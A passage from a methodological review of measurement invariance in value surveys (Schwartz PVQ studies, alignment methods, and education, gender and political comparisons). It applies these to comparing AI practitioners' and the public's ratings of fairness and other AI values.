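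Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) applied this method to Schwartz's 19 values in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. They modelled each value separately, using answers from 3,011 people in eight countries to 48 items from an early version of the PVQ-RR. An exact test of the same data had established scalar invariance for ten of the values. All 19 passed the approximate test, but stimulation, achievement and humility passed only after the researchers raised the allowed variance to 0.02.

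The exact results were more mixed than "ten of 19" suggests. According to the paper's comparison of the two methods, five values reached full or partial scalar invariance in all eight countries, seven did so in six or seven countries, and seven did so in none. The approximate method is usually, but not always, more lenient. Stimulation had full scalar invariance in every country but failed the first approximate test, probably because the two methods judge fit differently.

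It is hard to choose how much difference to allow. Cieciuch and colleagues ask whether even variances of 0.01 and 0.02 might be too liberal. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, supports the concern. For humility, which had only two items, loadings of 0.8 and a variance of 0.02 would mean that independent differences in the two intercepts could make two countries with the same latent mean appear to differ by up to about 0.25 standard deviations. Many real differences between groups are no larger than that. Researchers should choose the variance before seeing the data and show how the latent means change under other choices.

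The approximate method works best with many groups and many small differences that cancel out. It works badly when one item differs greatly between groups, because it pulls that item's estimate towards the average and distorts the estimates for the sound items. In *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018) applied the method to PVQ-21 data from 15 European Social Survey countries and could compare self-transcendence and conservation across only some of them.

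*Alignment* is designed for the opposite pattern, where most items work alike and a few differ a lot. It starts from the configural model, in which all loadings and intercepts may differ between groups. It then finds the latent means and variances that make most loadings and intercepts nearly equal and leave a few large differences, without changing the model's fit.

Alignment saves a lot of work when there are many groups. Immekus (2021), in *Multigroup CFA and Alignment Approaches for Testing Measurement Invariance*, used it to compare the schoolwork anxiety of boys and girls in 35 countries, which made 70 groups. Testing a single loading for every pair of countries would have taken 595 comparisons. By common rules of thumb, alignment is reliable when no more than 20% or 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ, though it sometimes works with more. But it always selects the solution with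 the fewest differences, so if two of three fairness items were biased in the same direction, it would wrongly identify the third as the biased one, as partial invariance would.

Neither method helps much in a study of practitioners and the public. With only two groups, small differences have little chance to cancel out, and alignment saves hardly any work. Three items per value also give little information about which item works differently. Partial invariance is easier to explain and should normally be the main analysis, with the looser methods as a check. If fewer than two of a value's items work alike in both groups, a more elaborate model is unlikely to make the comparison valid.

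### Do comparisons need invariance at all?

Some researchers think invariance tests have too much influence. The political scientist Christian Welzel, one of the main critics, objects in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016) that scholars discard measures whose items don't fit together well enough, even when the measures are strongly and meaningfully linked to what they should predict.

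Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance* that the test may fail even when both groups understand the items in the same way. When almost everyone in a group gives the top rating, the answers hardly vary, so the items cannot correlate strongly and the loadings change. This is a risk in AI surveys, where most ratings are high. If the public rates fairness closer to the top of the scale than practitioners do, the fairness items could fail for this reason alone.

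The critics also question the assumption that an underlying value causes people's answers to all the items meant to measure it. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption, which researchers can measure by adding up someone's beer, wine and spirits without expecting people who drink more beer to drink more wine. An index of AI fairness could similarly add up support for equal treatment, avoiding stereotypes and equal performance, whether or not the three are correlated, so factor analysis would be the wrong test for it.

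Bratt also reports that the psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) find invariance tests useful for understanding data quality but argue that the tests cannot replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that a measure is equivalent across groups. Their argument matters partly because an item may differ between groups due to something researchers want to measure. Practitioners may actually care less about whether a system works equally well for everyone. If so, letting that item's intercept differ between groups would remove part of the true gap in fairness.

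Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, defend the tests against Welzel and colleagues. They argue that factor models for ordered answers can handle ratings near the end of a scale, and that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as sums of separate parts. Their most important objection is that comparing a measure's links to other variables already assumes that the measure is comparable across groups. They use two examples to show that ignoring violations of invariance can substantially distort conclusions.

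Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, respond that the failures they studied came from arithmetic and did not make their index worse at explaining and predicting other variables. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that relying narrowly on a single tool is a mistake, but they do not think that finding the expected links with other variables is enough to rule out bias.

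The two sides accept different evidence:

| Position | Evidence that would support a comparison | Main limitation with practitioners and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Welzel and colleagues | The measure relates to other variables as theory predicts | Two groups are too few to test links between group averages |
| Robitzsch and Lüdtke | Substantive reasons to think that the items cover the same concept in both groups | Experts may disagree about those reasons |
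| Meuleman and colleagues | A suitable factor model in which loadings and intercepts are equal, at least partly or approximately | The model can miss a bias that affects every item |

Correlations with other variables are weak evidence that two groups' averages can be compared. If every practitioner rated fairness half a point too low, their average would be wrong, but their fairness ratings would still correlate exactly as before with universalism, politics or anything else. Researchers comparing 50 countries can also check whether national averages correlate with outside statistics, but this check doesn't work with two groups, because a straight line fits any two points.

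Factor analysis has a similar problem. If practitioners rated all three fairness items half a point too low, and the items had equal loadings, the model would estimate a lower latent mean for practitioners and the items would pass every step of the invariance test. The test can therefore detect a bias in one fairness item that the others don't share, but it can't show that practitioners and the public use the whole scale in the same way.

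Bratt takes a middle position. Using European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, he compared countries' simple average scores for social and political trust with factor scores that allowed for differences between items. The two were practically indistinguishable, although simple averages can make results look more precise than they are. This suggests that a simple description of group differences can hold even when the questions fail the test. But his result is not strong evidence about a few hundred practitioners rating AI, because the subject is different and the sample is much smaller.

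When a survey has enough items, researchers should run the test. If the questions fail it, they should investigate why instead of automatically abandoning the comparison.

### Too few items and too few practitioners

With a single item, researchers observe only one average rating in each group, and that average depends on an unknown intercept, loading and latent mean. A gap between the groups' averages could come from any of the three. Adding respondents would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not show its source.

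Each AI value therefore needs several items. Three are just enough to estimate the loadings for one value on its own, but a three-item model reproduces the correlations perfectly, so researchers cannot test whether the items belong together. The first thing they can test is whether the loadings are equal across groups. To test whether the items belong together, researchers can add a fourth item or model several values at once.

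Splitting the 2022 definition of fairness into three items would also remove a likely problem, which is that one question combines several ideas. Leitgöb and colleagues report randomised experiments that compared such questions with versions split into separate questions and found strong violations of metric and scalar invariance. The new items may therefore not be comparable with the old one, so researchers who want to track changes since 2022 should also keep the original question.

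The 140 practitioners analysed in the 2022 survey would also be far too few for a full model of the 57-item PVQ-RR. The model has 57 loadings, 57 error variances and 171 correlations between the 19 values. That makes 285 quantities to estimate in each group, or about two per practitioner, before adding the intercepts.

Researchers can divide the model into smaller ones. A model of self-transcendence with 18 items has 51 quantities to estimate, and a model of a single value with three items has six. The smaller models are more practical but provide less information. For example, if researchers analyse power separately from achievement, they cannot discover that an item about wealth belongs partly to achievement, as it did in the PVQ-21.

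A *MIMIC model* (multiple indicators, multiple causes) is another option for small groups. It combines practitioners and the public in one analysis and includes group membership as a predictor:

answer = intercept + loading × value + direct effect × group + error

Here, group is 1 for practitioners and 0 for the public. The direct effect is the difference in answers to an item between practitioners and members of the public with the same underlying concern for fairness. In the invented example, it would be −0.6 for the third item and zero for the others. The basic model assumes that the loadings are equal in both groups, so researchers must add an interaction between the value and the group to test this. At least one item must have no direct effect, since otherwise the model cannot separate bias from a real difference in concern.

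If a test with few practitioners finds no bias, that is only weak evidence that the questions work alike in both groups. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the average answers of 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public has a margin of error of about 0.19 points. The significant gaps in the 2022 ratings, converted to the five-point scale, were between about 0.23 and 0.40 points. The test could easily miss a bias nearly as large as the smallest of these gaps. Researchers should report confidence intervals for the direct effects, which show how much bias the data can rule out.

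Researchers can also prevent some problems by giving both groups the same questionnaire in the same way. Leitgöb and colleagues review research which found that changing the number of points on a rating scale can break invariance. Answers on phones and computers were comparable when people chose from ordinary buttons, but not when they marked a position on a continuous line. Comparisons between interviews and self-completed surveys gave mixed results, with more problems in experiments. These results are another reason to be cautious when comparing practitioners who answer online with a national sample that answered in person.

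### Checks that work with a single item

**Cognitive interviews** can reveal whether people interpret a question differently before the main survey begins. An interviewer asks people to think aloud as they answer, or follows up with questions such as "What does 'fair' mean to you here?" and "Why did you choose 'very important'?" Each round usually involves five to 15 people, so it can identify a problem but not show how common it is. A study of practitioners and the public should interview both groups, since people often do not realise they have understood a question differently from its author.

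Leitgöb and colleagues give an example from a survey question about pride in a country's social security system. The national-identity scale that included it had metric but not scalar invariance across five countries, so the countries' averages were not comparable. Answers to open-ended follow-up questions helped to explain why. Many Mexican respondents had thought of public safety and violence, while Americans mostly thought of retirement benefits and Spaniards of health care.

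These answers came from *web probing*, in which an online survey asks an open question after a rating. It reaches far more people than interviews, though nobody can ask a respondent to clarify a vague answer. A survey about AI could ask a random fifth of each group what they had in mind when they rated fairness. Coders who do not know which group an answer came from could then count how many people mentioned error rates, equal treatment or the right to a hearing.

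**Anchoring vignettes** measure differences in scale use. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale that they use for themselves. For example:

*Maria thinks a bank should correct an AI system that rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but only if the correction is cheap. How important is fairness in AI to Maria?*

Everyone reads the same description of Maria, so if practitioners say that fairness is "moderately important" to her and the public says "very important", practitioners probably have a higher standard for the top answers. Researchers can then compare whether respondents place themselves below, level with or above Maria, rather than which labels they chose. This addresses the bias that factor analysis misses, where one group rates every item lower.

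The method assumes that people apply the same standard to Maria as to themselves, and that both groups understand her position in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful if the description is technical, because an engineer may know that the correction would be difficult and see Maria as more demanding than other readers do. Each value should have at least two vignettes at clearly different levels, so that researchers can check whether both groups rank them in the same order.

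Comparing results across response formats is the easiest check to add. If practitioners rate privacy lower relative to other values than the public does, and also choose it less often in best–worst sets, their use of the rating scale is unlikely to explain the result.

Each check covers a different source of error:

| Check | Detects different scale use | Detects different understanding |
|---|---|---|
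| Multigroup factor analysis | Only when it affects some items more than others | Often, with several items per value |
| Cognitive interviews and web probing | Sometimes, when people explain their choice of answer | Yes |
| Anchoring vignettes | Yes, if both assumptions hold | Only for the vignettes themselves |
| Agreement across formats | Yes, for relative priorities | No |

Similar results across question formats don't show that two groups understand the questions the same way, because people carry the same interpretation from one task to the next. A survey with only one item per value should therefore include at least one open question asking respondents what they had in mind.

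## How comparable the answers are across education, gender and politics

Practitioners tend to be more educated and more liberal than the public, and a larger share of them are men. Any of these differences could create a gap in the two groups' answers that has nothing to do with building AI. The gap might reflect a real difference in values, for example if educated people value security less, or it might come from the questionnaire. Studies that compare people by education, gender and politics give some idea of how often the questionnaire causes such gaps.

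### Three levels of schooling in Germany

Steinmetz and colleagues tested whether a PVQ works the same way for people with different amounts of schooling. In 2003, a survey company interviewed 1,677 Germans aged 16 to 60 by telephone, using a shortened questionnaire with 28 one-sentence portraits and a four-point scale. Universalism and tradition had two portraits each, and the other eight values had three each. The researchers compared 277 people who had finished lower secondary school, 645 who had finished intermediate secondary school and 606 who had the school certificate needed for university.

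The loadings were equal in all three education groups, so relationships between values and other characteristics can be compared across them. The researchers had expected the less educated groups to answer less consistently, as earlier studies had found for political attitudes, which would have meant lower loadings and more random error. Random error did differ for 12 of the 28 items, but in no consistent direction. The highly educated group had less error than the least educated on seven items and more on four. These results are encouraging for the PVQ, which Schwartz designed partly for people who find abstract values difficult.

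The intercepts were less uniform, differing for nine items. Eight of these differences involved the highly educated group, whose intercepts were lower for five items and higher for three. Centring cannot correct this mix of higher and lower intercepts, because it subtracts the same amount from all of a person's answers.

Self-direction, hedonism, universalism and tradition each had only one item with the same intercept in the highly educated group as in the least educated group. The usual rule requires two, so Steinmetz and colleagues advise caution when comparing the highly educated group's averages for these four values with other groups' averages. They could compare averages for the other six values, although achievement, power and benevolence also had one biased item each.

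Steinmetz and colleagues rejected the model with equal intercepts because it clearly failed the chi-square test. Researchers who relied on the comparative fit index would have accepted the model and compared all ten averages, because the index fell only from .955 to .949, which is within the usual allowance of .01. However, the index measures the fit of all 28 items together, so a few biased items hardly change it, even though they can matter a great deal for a value that has only two or three items.

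### How much one item can change an education gap

The table shows how the bias affects two values. The calculation, which is not in the paper, combines the published intercepts, loadings and latent means to get each group's expected average for each item. The last column shows how much higher or lower the highly educated group's latent mean would be if that item were the unbiased one.

| Item | Least educated | Highly educated | Gap in the latent mean if this item is unbiased |
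|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism, first item | 3.39 | 3.35 | −0.04 |
| Universalism, second item | 3.29 | 3.11 | −0.18 |
| Self-direction, first item | 3.40 | 3.54 | +0.15 |
| Self-direction, second item | 3.33 | 3.29 | −0.04 |
| Self-direction, third item | 3.20 | 3.46 | +0.25 |

Averaging the two universalism items gives 3.34 for the least educated group and 3.23 for the highly educated group, a gap of 0.11. According to the published model, only 0.04 of this gap is a difference in universalism. The other 0.07 comes from the second item, whose intercept is 0.14 lower in the highly educated group.

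This split assumes that the first item is unbiased, but two items are not enough to tell which one is. If the second item is unbiased instead, the true gap is 0.18, more than four times the published estimate. The simple average falls between these two estimates.

Self-direction is a bigger concern, because researchers might expect people who build new technology to value independent thought and action. The simple averages are 3.31 and 3.43, so the highly educated group appears to value self-direction more. The first and third items support this, but the second points slightly the other way. Schwartz found in eight countries that more educated people valued self-direction more, which makes a positive gap more plausible. But if those studies used simple averages, they could have the same bias.

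The highly educated group differed clearly on some of the values that passed the test. It valued security about 0.65 standard deviations less than the other two groups did, conformity about 0.5 less, and power about 0.45 more. These differences are much larger than the biases in the table. If practitioners value security less than the public does, education could easily be part of the reason.

According to one passage in the paper, the highly educated group valued benevolence more, but the published latent means are 3.36 for this group and 3.47 for the other two. The means are probably correct, because the same passage also reverses a difference in how much groups valued tradition, which the paper describes correctly elsewhere.

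Education causes similar problems in Czech data from the European Social Survey. Anyzova (2014), in *Srovnatelnost Schwartzovy hodnotove skaly*, could compare the averages of seven merged values over time within the country, but comparing education or age groups required merging some groups or leaving them out.

The German results may not fully apply to AI practitioners. Many practitioners have a university degree, while people in the most educated group in the German study needed only to have qualified for university entry. The survey is also more than 20 years old and used a shortened questionnaire that few other studies have used. A new study should therefore repeat the test on its own data.

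### Small differences between men and women

Men and women differ less in their basic values than the German education groups did. *Sex differences in value priorities* (Schwartz and Rubel, 2005) combined 127 samples from 70 countries, with 77,528 people. Men valued power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction more than women did. Women placed more value on benevolence and universalism and, less consistently, on security. Men and women did not differ on tradition or conformity.

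The median difference between men and women was 0.15 standard deviations, and the largest, for power, was 0.32. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen man values power more than a randomly chosen woman about 59% of the time. A group that is 80% men would score only about 0.1 standard deviations higher on power than a group that is half men. Sex generally explained less of the variation in values than age did, and much less than culture.

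The gap between men's and women's values may be larger in countries where men and women are more equal. Stefani and Prati (2021), in *Are Dimensions of Gender Inequality Uniformly Associated With Human Values?*, summarise a 2009 study by Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz that found this pattern for benevolence, universalism, power, achievement and stimulation. The median across 70 countries could therefore understate the gap on these values in more equal countries.

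Because the differences are small, even a modest bias in the questions could create or hide one. If men and women with the same values differed by 0.3 standard deviations on one of three items, that item alone would make their averages across the three differ by 0.1, or two thirds of the median sex difference.

### Whether men and women mean the same things by their values

*Meanings of basic values for women and men* (Struch, Schwartz and Van Der Kloot, 2002) looked for sex differences in what values mean. It used survey answers from 11,244 people in eight cultural regions, including the United States, France and Finland. The researchers mapped the values for each group with multidimensional scaling, then rotated and resized the maps to see how well they matched. For example, if women connected ambition with helping others and men connected it with power, ambition would be in a different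 place on the two maps.

The study compared what the two main axes of the circle, the ten basic values and 45 individual items mean to men and women. It found no sex difference that held across cultures, and no sign that the effect of sex depended on the culture. But the maps of men's and women's values can match perfectly even if men rate one item half a point too high, so the study supports comparing relationships between values but provides little evidence on whether averages can be compared.

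Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also tested whether men's and women's averages can be compared. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, they gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and fitted a separate model for each of the four higher-order values. Requiring equal intercepts for men and women lowered the comparative fit index by no more than .002 in any model, so all four easily reached scalar invariance.

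Wang and colleagues describe this as a test of the four higher-order values, but the degrees of freedom indicate that each model also kept the narrower values separate, with six of them for self-transcendence. The result therefore gives some support for comparing men and women on all 19 values.

The Chinese models would probably have failed the chi-square test that Steinmetz and colleagues used. Making the intercepts equal raised chi-square by 36 to 143, for six to 12 added restrictions. With a sample this large, even trivial differences produce such increases. The German study failed and the Chinese study passed partly because they applied different standards. Both studies report the comparative fit index. Equal intercepts lowered it slightly more across German education groups (by .006) than between Chinese men and women, and neither drop exceeds the usual limit.

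The Chinese sample is also a poor match for a study of practitioners. Of the 8,515 people whose age and sex were both known, 58% were aged 11 to 17. Working adults might answer differently, particularly on achievement and power.

Age was a much bigger problem than sex. The loadings were roughly equal across seven age groups, but the fit index fell by .024 to .032 when the intercepts had to be equal too. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing age groups' averages directly. The groups ranged in age from 11 to 60, and the oldest had only 91 members, so answers might be more comparable among working-age adults alone. Researchers should still check for age bias if their practitioners are younger than the public sample.

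There is less evidence on whether averages are comparable for Western adults. In the Czech data, Anyzova could only sometimes compare men's and women's averages for the seven merged values. A study in the United States or Western Europe can reasonably assume that men and women understand the PVQ in the same way, but it should test the intercepts before interpreting a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

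### How basic values differ between left and right

People on the left and right tend to have different basic values, in a pattern that fits Schwartz's circle. Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2011), in *Basic Personal Values and the Meaning of Left-Right Political Orientations*, used representative samples from 20 countries in the European Social Survey. In the countries they classed as liberal or traditional, people who gave more importance to universalism and benevolence tended to be on the left, and people who gave more importance to conformity and tradition tended to be on the right. In postcommunist countries, values explained little of people's political orientation.

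Values are fairly weakly linked to actual votes. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) compared the values of 20,464 people with expert ratings of the parties they had voted for. Values shared 8% of their variation with a party's position on cultural issues, such as civil liberties and national tradition, and 4% with its position on economic issues (correlations of about .28 and .20). Universalism was the value most strongly linked to vote choice.

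The links were generally stronger among more educated voters. This may be because they know more about what the parties stand for. The German study gives little support for the other possible explanation, that educated people answer the PVQ more accurately, since loadings were equal and errors did not consistently fall with education. With AI, the links could likewise be stronger among practitioners, who know more than the public about what each property of a system involves.

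A left-leaning group of practitioners would therefore probably value universalism more than the public does, and conformity and tradition less, regardless of what work they do. This would be a real difference in values if the questionnaire works the same way for people on the left and right.

### No direct test across political groups

No published study appears to have tested whether the PVQ has equal loadings and intercepts for liberals and conservatives, although a less prominent one may have. This is surprising because many researchers have used Schwartz's questionnaires to explain political views.

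People with strong political views may use the response scale differently. *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values* (Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock, 2019) used PVQ-21 data from 20 European countries and Israel to compare 2,264 people at the far left of an 11-point political scale and 2,262 at the far right with 18,705 in the centre. Scores varied more within the far left than within the centre on all ten values, and more within the far right than within the centre on every value except conformity.

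Hanel and colleagues conclude that people who share an extreme political position do not necessarily share the same values. But people who choose the end of a political scale may also tend to choose the ends of other scales, which would make their answers more varied even if their values were not. Their ratings of trust in institutions and of well-being also varied more, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, since people at the political extremes may really differ more in trust and well-being.

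The closest thing to a direct test of comparability across politics used questionnaires other than Schwartz's. Brandt, He and Bender (2021), in *Registered Report*, examined 28 psychological characteristics, including personality traits, self-esteem and attitudes to inequality. They used an American volunteer sample, with almost 4,000 people for each scale, and a representative Dutch sample of about 5,100. Their model allowed each item's loading and intercept to change gradually from the liberal or left-wing end of a political scale to the other. They counted an item as biased if liberals and conservatives at the same level of the underlying characteristic answered it differently.

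On average, the tests flagged 50% of the items on an American scale as biased and 37% on a Dutch one. They flagged nine of the ten items on the American scale for humanitarianism and egalitarianism, the closest of these measures to universalism and fairness, but none of the nine American items for agreeableness. Intercepts differed more often than loadings.

Most of these biases had little effect on the final comparison. All the effects were correlations below .25, and samples of 4,000 are large enough to detect very small ones. Some items were biased towards liberals and others towards conservatives, so the errors partly cancelled out. After correcting for these errors, Brandt and colleagues found mostly similar political differences, though a few conclusions changed.

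This result is more reassuring for long scales than for short ones. Most scales in the study had between 8 and 20 items, which gives biases in individual items more chance to cancel out. The PVQ-21 has only two items for most values, and the 2022 AI survey had one.

Brandt and colleagues also describe a case in which a misread item did change the conclusion. Researchers had often found that religious people scored much lower on open-minded thinking. Some of the items said that people should always revise their beliefs when they get new evidence, and religious respondents interpreted these items very differently than other respondents did. When researchers reworded or removed them, the link between religiosity and open-mindedness became much weaker. Similarly, a political group could look indifferent to fairness when its members only object to the wording of a fairness item.

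### Three meanings of fairness

People who agree that an AI system should be fair may still disagree about what it should do. One may want it to apply the same rule to everyone (equal treatment), another to approve the same share of each group (equal outcomes), and a third to choose the best-qualified applicants (merit).

These ideas can lead to different decisions about the same people. Suppose a bank can make 100 loans and receives applications from 100 older and 100 younger people. Of the older applicants, 50 have high incomes and 25 have middle incomes. Of the younger applicants, 30 have high incomes and 25 have middle incomes. People with high incomes are the most likely to repay. Among those with middle incomes, older people are slightly more likely to repay than younger ones.

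| What the bank's system does | Meaning of fairness | Loans to older people | Loans to younger people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone with a high income, then holds a lottery among those with middle incomes | Equal treatment | About 60 | About 40 |
| Approves the people most likely to repay, taking age into account | Merit, judged by the chance of repayment | 70 | 30 |
| Approves the same number from each age group | Equal outcomes | 50 | 50 |

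A supporter of any of these rules could call fairness "extremely important" and think the other two rules are unfair. A survey that collects only importance ratings would put supporters of all three rules in the same category.

The definition of fairness in the 2022 survey mentions equal treatment but not merit. Respondents who think fairness means rewarding the best-qualified person may give it a low rating without caring any less about fairness as they understand it.

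Liberals in that survey rated fairness significantly higher than conservatives did. Some of the difference may come from the wording, but the survey had only one fairness item, so it can't show how much. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether liberals and conservatives, or people with more and less education, think of different things when they rate fairness in AI.

The equal loadings in the German PVQ study do not show that answers about AI are comparable across education levels. Steinmetz and colleagues warn against applying their result to other subjects, because education and interest in politics strongly affect how well questions measure political attitudes. Judgements about fairness in AI are probably closer to political attitudes than to personal goals, since they concern how institutions should treat people.

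### How Germans and Americans rated the reduction of bias

The German and American survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch shows how ratings differ between political, gender and education groups. In March 2024, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important four criteria were to them when choosing an AI service. One criterion was that developers try to reduce biases, "ensuring fairness and equity in treatment and decision-making" across groups. Americans rated it 5.54 on average and Germans 4.75.

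The table gives the coefficients for this item from separate regressions for each country, which also control for age, AI use, party and support for free speech. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The relative figures, which are not in the paper, are these coefficients minus the average coefficient for all four criteria: accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting a vision of a better society.

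| Characteristic | US: published | US: relative | Germany: published | Germany: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point more conservative, on a seven-point scale | −0.11* | −0.07 | −0.16* | −0.03 |
| Women, compared with men | 0.53* | +0.13 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

The political difference in ratings of reducing bias is larger in Germany, but most of it arises because Germans on the right gave lower ratings to all four criteria. In the United States, more than half of the difference remains after subtracting the average. The remaining gap between the two ends of the political scale is about 0.4 points in the United States and about 0.2 in Germany. American conservatives therefore seem to give reducing bias a lower priority, as well as a lower rating.

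The wording may contribute to this, because the item combines "fairness" with "equity", which in American politics often means equal outcomes or extra help for disadvantaged groups. A conservative who supports equal treatment but opposes equal outcomes cannot show this in a single answer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected liberals to put more emphasis on equity and social justice, and conservatives on order, safety and personal responsibility.

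American women rated reducing bias about half a point higher than men did. The researchers grouped the few respondents of other genders with women. Women's average rating across the four criteria was also higher, by about three quarters as much. In Germany, the gap was small and could be due to chance. Because the gap differs so much between the two countries, it is unlikely to come only from a general difference in how men and women use rating scales.

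People with a postgraduate degree rated reducing bias about the same as other people in both countries. This is some evidence against a large education gap in ratings, but the groups might still understand fairness differently. Highly educated respondents might think of error rates and others of equal treatment, and both might choose 6. In Germany, though, people with a postgraduate degree rated accuracy 0.43 points higher than other people did.

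### Asking people which decision is fair

To find out what people mean by fairness, researchers can ask them to choose between concrete results. After respondents rate the importance of fairness, researchers could describe the bank's three options and ask which is fairest. The options should appear in random order and without the labels "merit" or "equal outcomes", which might remind people of political arguments.

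The answers would help to interpret the ratings in three situations:

- If two groups choose similar options but give different ratings, the gap in ratings is more likely to reflect a difference in concern or in scale use than in meaning.
- If they give the same ratings but choose different options, they agree on the word and disagree about what an AI system should do.
- If both differ, researchers should report the ratings separately for people who chose each option, so that they compare practitioners and members of the public with similar ideas of fairness.

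One example about bank loans is not enough, because someone may favour equal outcomes for loans but merit for medical school places. Two or three examples from different areas would show whether a person's choice reflects a general idea of fairness. Small differences between groups would also be hard to detect. With the sample sizes of the 2022 survey (140 practitioners and 516 members of the public), the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about nine percentage points. If researchers split the public into three equal political groups, the margin of error for the difference between any two would be about 11 points.

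A survey could also ask people to rate the importance of each meaning separately, with items such as "The system should apply the same rule to everyone" and "The system should approve similar shares of each group." Factor analysis would then show whether answers to the items vary together. Support for the two might be correlated among liberals but unrelated among conservatives. If so, an average of the items would measure different things in the two groups, and researchers should analyse each item separately. This check is most useful in a large public sample, before a smaller study recruits practitioners.

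### Which comparisons the evidence permits

The table covers basic values first, then fairness in AI. The strength ratings are judgements based on the size and type of the studies.

| Characteristic | Main evidence | Strength | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, basic values | Steinmetz and colleagues: equal loadings, but too few unbiased items to compare averages for four of ten values; Anyzova: some groups not comparable | Moderate | Relationships; averages for stimulation, achievement, power, security, conformity and benevolence. For self-direction, hedonism, universalism and tradition, only after a new test |
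| Gender, basic values | Struch and colleagues: no consistent difference in meaning; Wang and colleagues: equal loadings and intercepts | Fairly strong for relationships; moderate for averages, because the main test is Chinese and most participants were young | Relationships and, after a check of the intercepts, averages |
| Age, basic values | Wang and colleagues: similar loadings but different intercepts | Moderate | Relationships; averages only after a test among adults |
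| Politics, basic values | No known direct test; Brandt and colleagues: many biased items on other scales, but mostly similar group differences after correction | Weak | Relationships and averages, both provisionally, with several items per value |
| Politics, fairness in AI | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch: conservatives rate reducing bias lower | Weak on meaning, because there is only one item | Ratings of that particular wording, not concern for fairness in general |
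| Gender and education, fairness in AI | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch: a clear gender gap only in the United States, and no clear education gap | Weak on meaning, for the same reason | Ratings of that particular wording |

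## Separating profession from education, gender and politics

A gap between practitioners and the public may arise because researchers recruited unusual practitioners, or because people who go into AI already differed from the public in education and politics. Both problems affect the 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, and its published figures allow a rough estimate of their effect.

### Who counts as a practitioner and how to reach them

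Nobody keeps a register of people who work in AI, so researchers have to decide who counts as a practitioner and then find them. Jakesch and colleagues invited people in the United States whose work related to AI or machine learning. Of their 175 self-described practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came through internal mailing lists at a large technology company.

An open call mostly reaches people who follow the researchers or share their interests, and these researchers study responsible AI. If people who care about AI ethics were the most likely to respond, they may have picked fairness and inclusiveness more often than typical practitioners would, which would exaggerate the gap in priorities. They would probably also rate responsible-AI values higher than their colleagues do, which would make the gap in ratings look smaller than it is.

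Conference records give researchers a list to sample from. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, researchers collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They emailed 7,933 people, and 1,013 (about 13%) took part. The conferences included trade shows and meetings on AI ethics as well as technical ones, but the list leaves out engineers who build products and never publish or speak about them.

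Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) also used author lists to recruit AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, and their final sample of 582 was 6.2% of those who received the invitation. The invitation mentioned AI but not machine consciousness, so people with strong views on that topic had no special reason to respond. However, the study compared an international sample of researchers with American adults, so some of the differences it found could come from nationality.

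Employers can survey staff who never publish. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of the AI company Anthropic with US adults. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the staff sample had 1,334 people from every department. It therefore probably includes lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. They all work for one company with its own culture and financial interests.

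*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) takes the more unusual approach of studying prominent people. It sorts statements from published interviews with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of AI influencers into hopes and fears, and compares these with survey answers from 330 Americans. The list includes 43 founders and chief executives, and 11% of its members are billionaires. They have a lot of influence over AI, but what a chief executive tells a magazine is not comparable to an anonymous survey answer.

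Results can vary considerably depending on which practitioners are surveyed. In the mostly European survey by Loakman and Lin, 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. This 23-point difference is more than half the 39-point gap between Pew's experts and the American public. The surveys also differ in question wording, country and year, so recruitment is only one possible reason for it.

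Pew left its experts' answers unweighted because no reliable figures exist for the make-up of the profession. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the 2022 practitioners had the right proportion of women or liberals. A new survey should therefore recruit through at least two routes, record which one each person came from, and check whether the results agree. It should also ask what work each person does, such as training models, building products or writing policy.

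The quotas that matched the public sample to the US census did not cover education or politics, two of the characteristics on which practitioners differed most from other respondents.

### When more of one group fails the checks

The attention checks removed 31% of the public sample and 20% of the practitioners. This difference is larger than chance would normally produce, and its effect on the results depends on why people failed.

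Some of the participants who failed were probably careless. Random answers on a five-point scale average 3, while the remaining members of the public averaged about 4.1 and the remaining practitioners about 3.85, judging by the regression coefficients. If everyone who failed had answered at random, keeping them would have lowered the public's average by about 0.34 points and the practitioners' by about 0.17. That would have hidden about two thirds of the gap between the groups, which averages 0.25 points after adjustment, so the researchers would have been right to exclude them.

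Other people may have failed because they found the scenarios hard to follow. These people probably have less education than those who passed, and AI systems affect them too. Excluding them makes the public sample more like the practitioners, so any difference linked to education looks smaller than it is.

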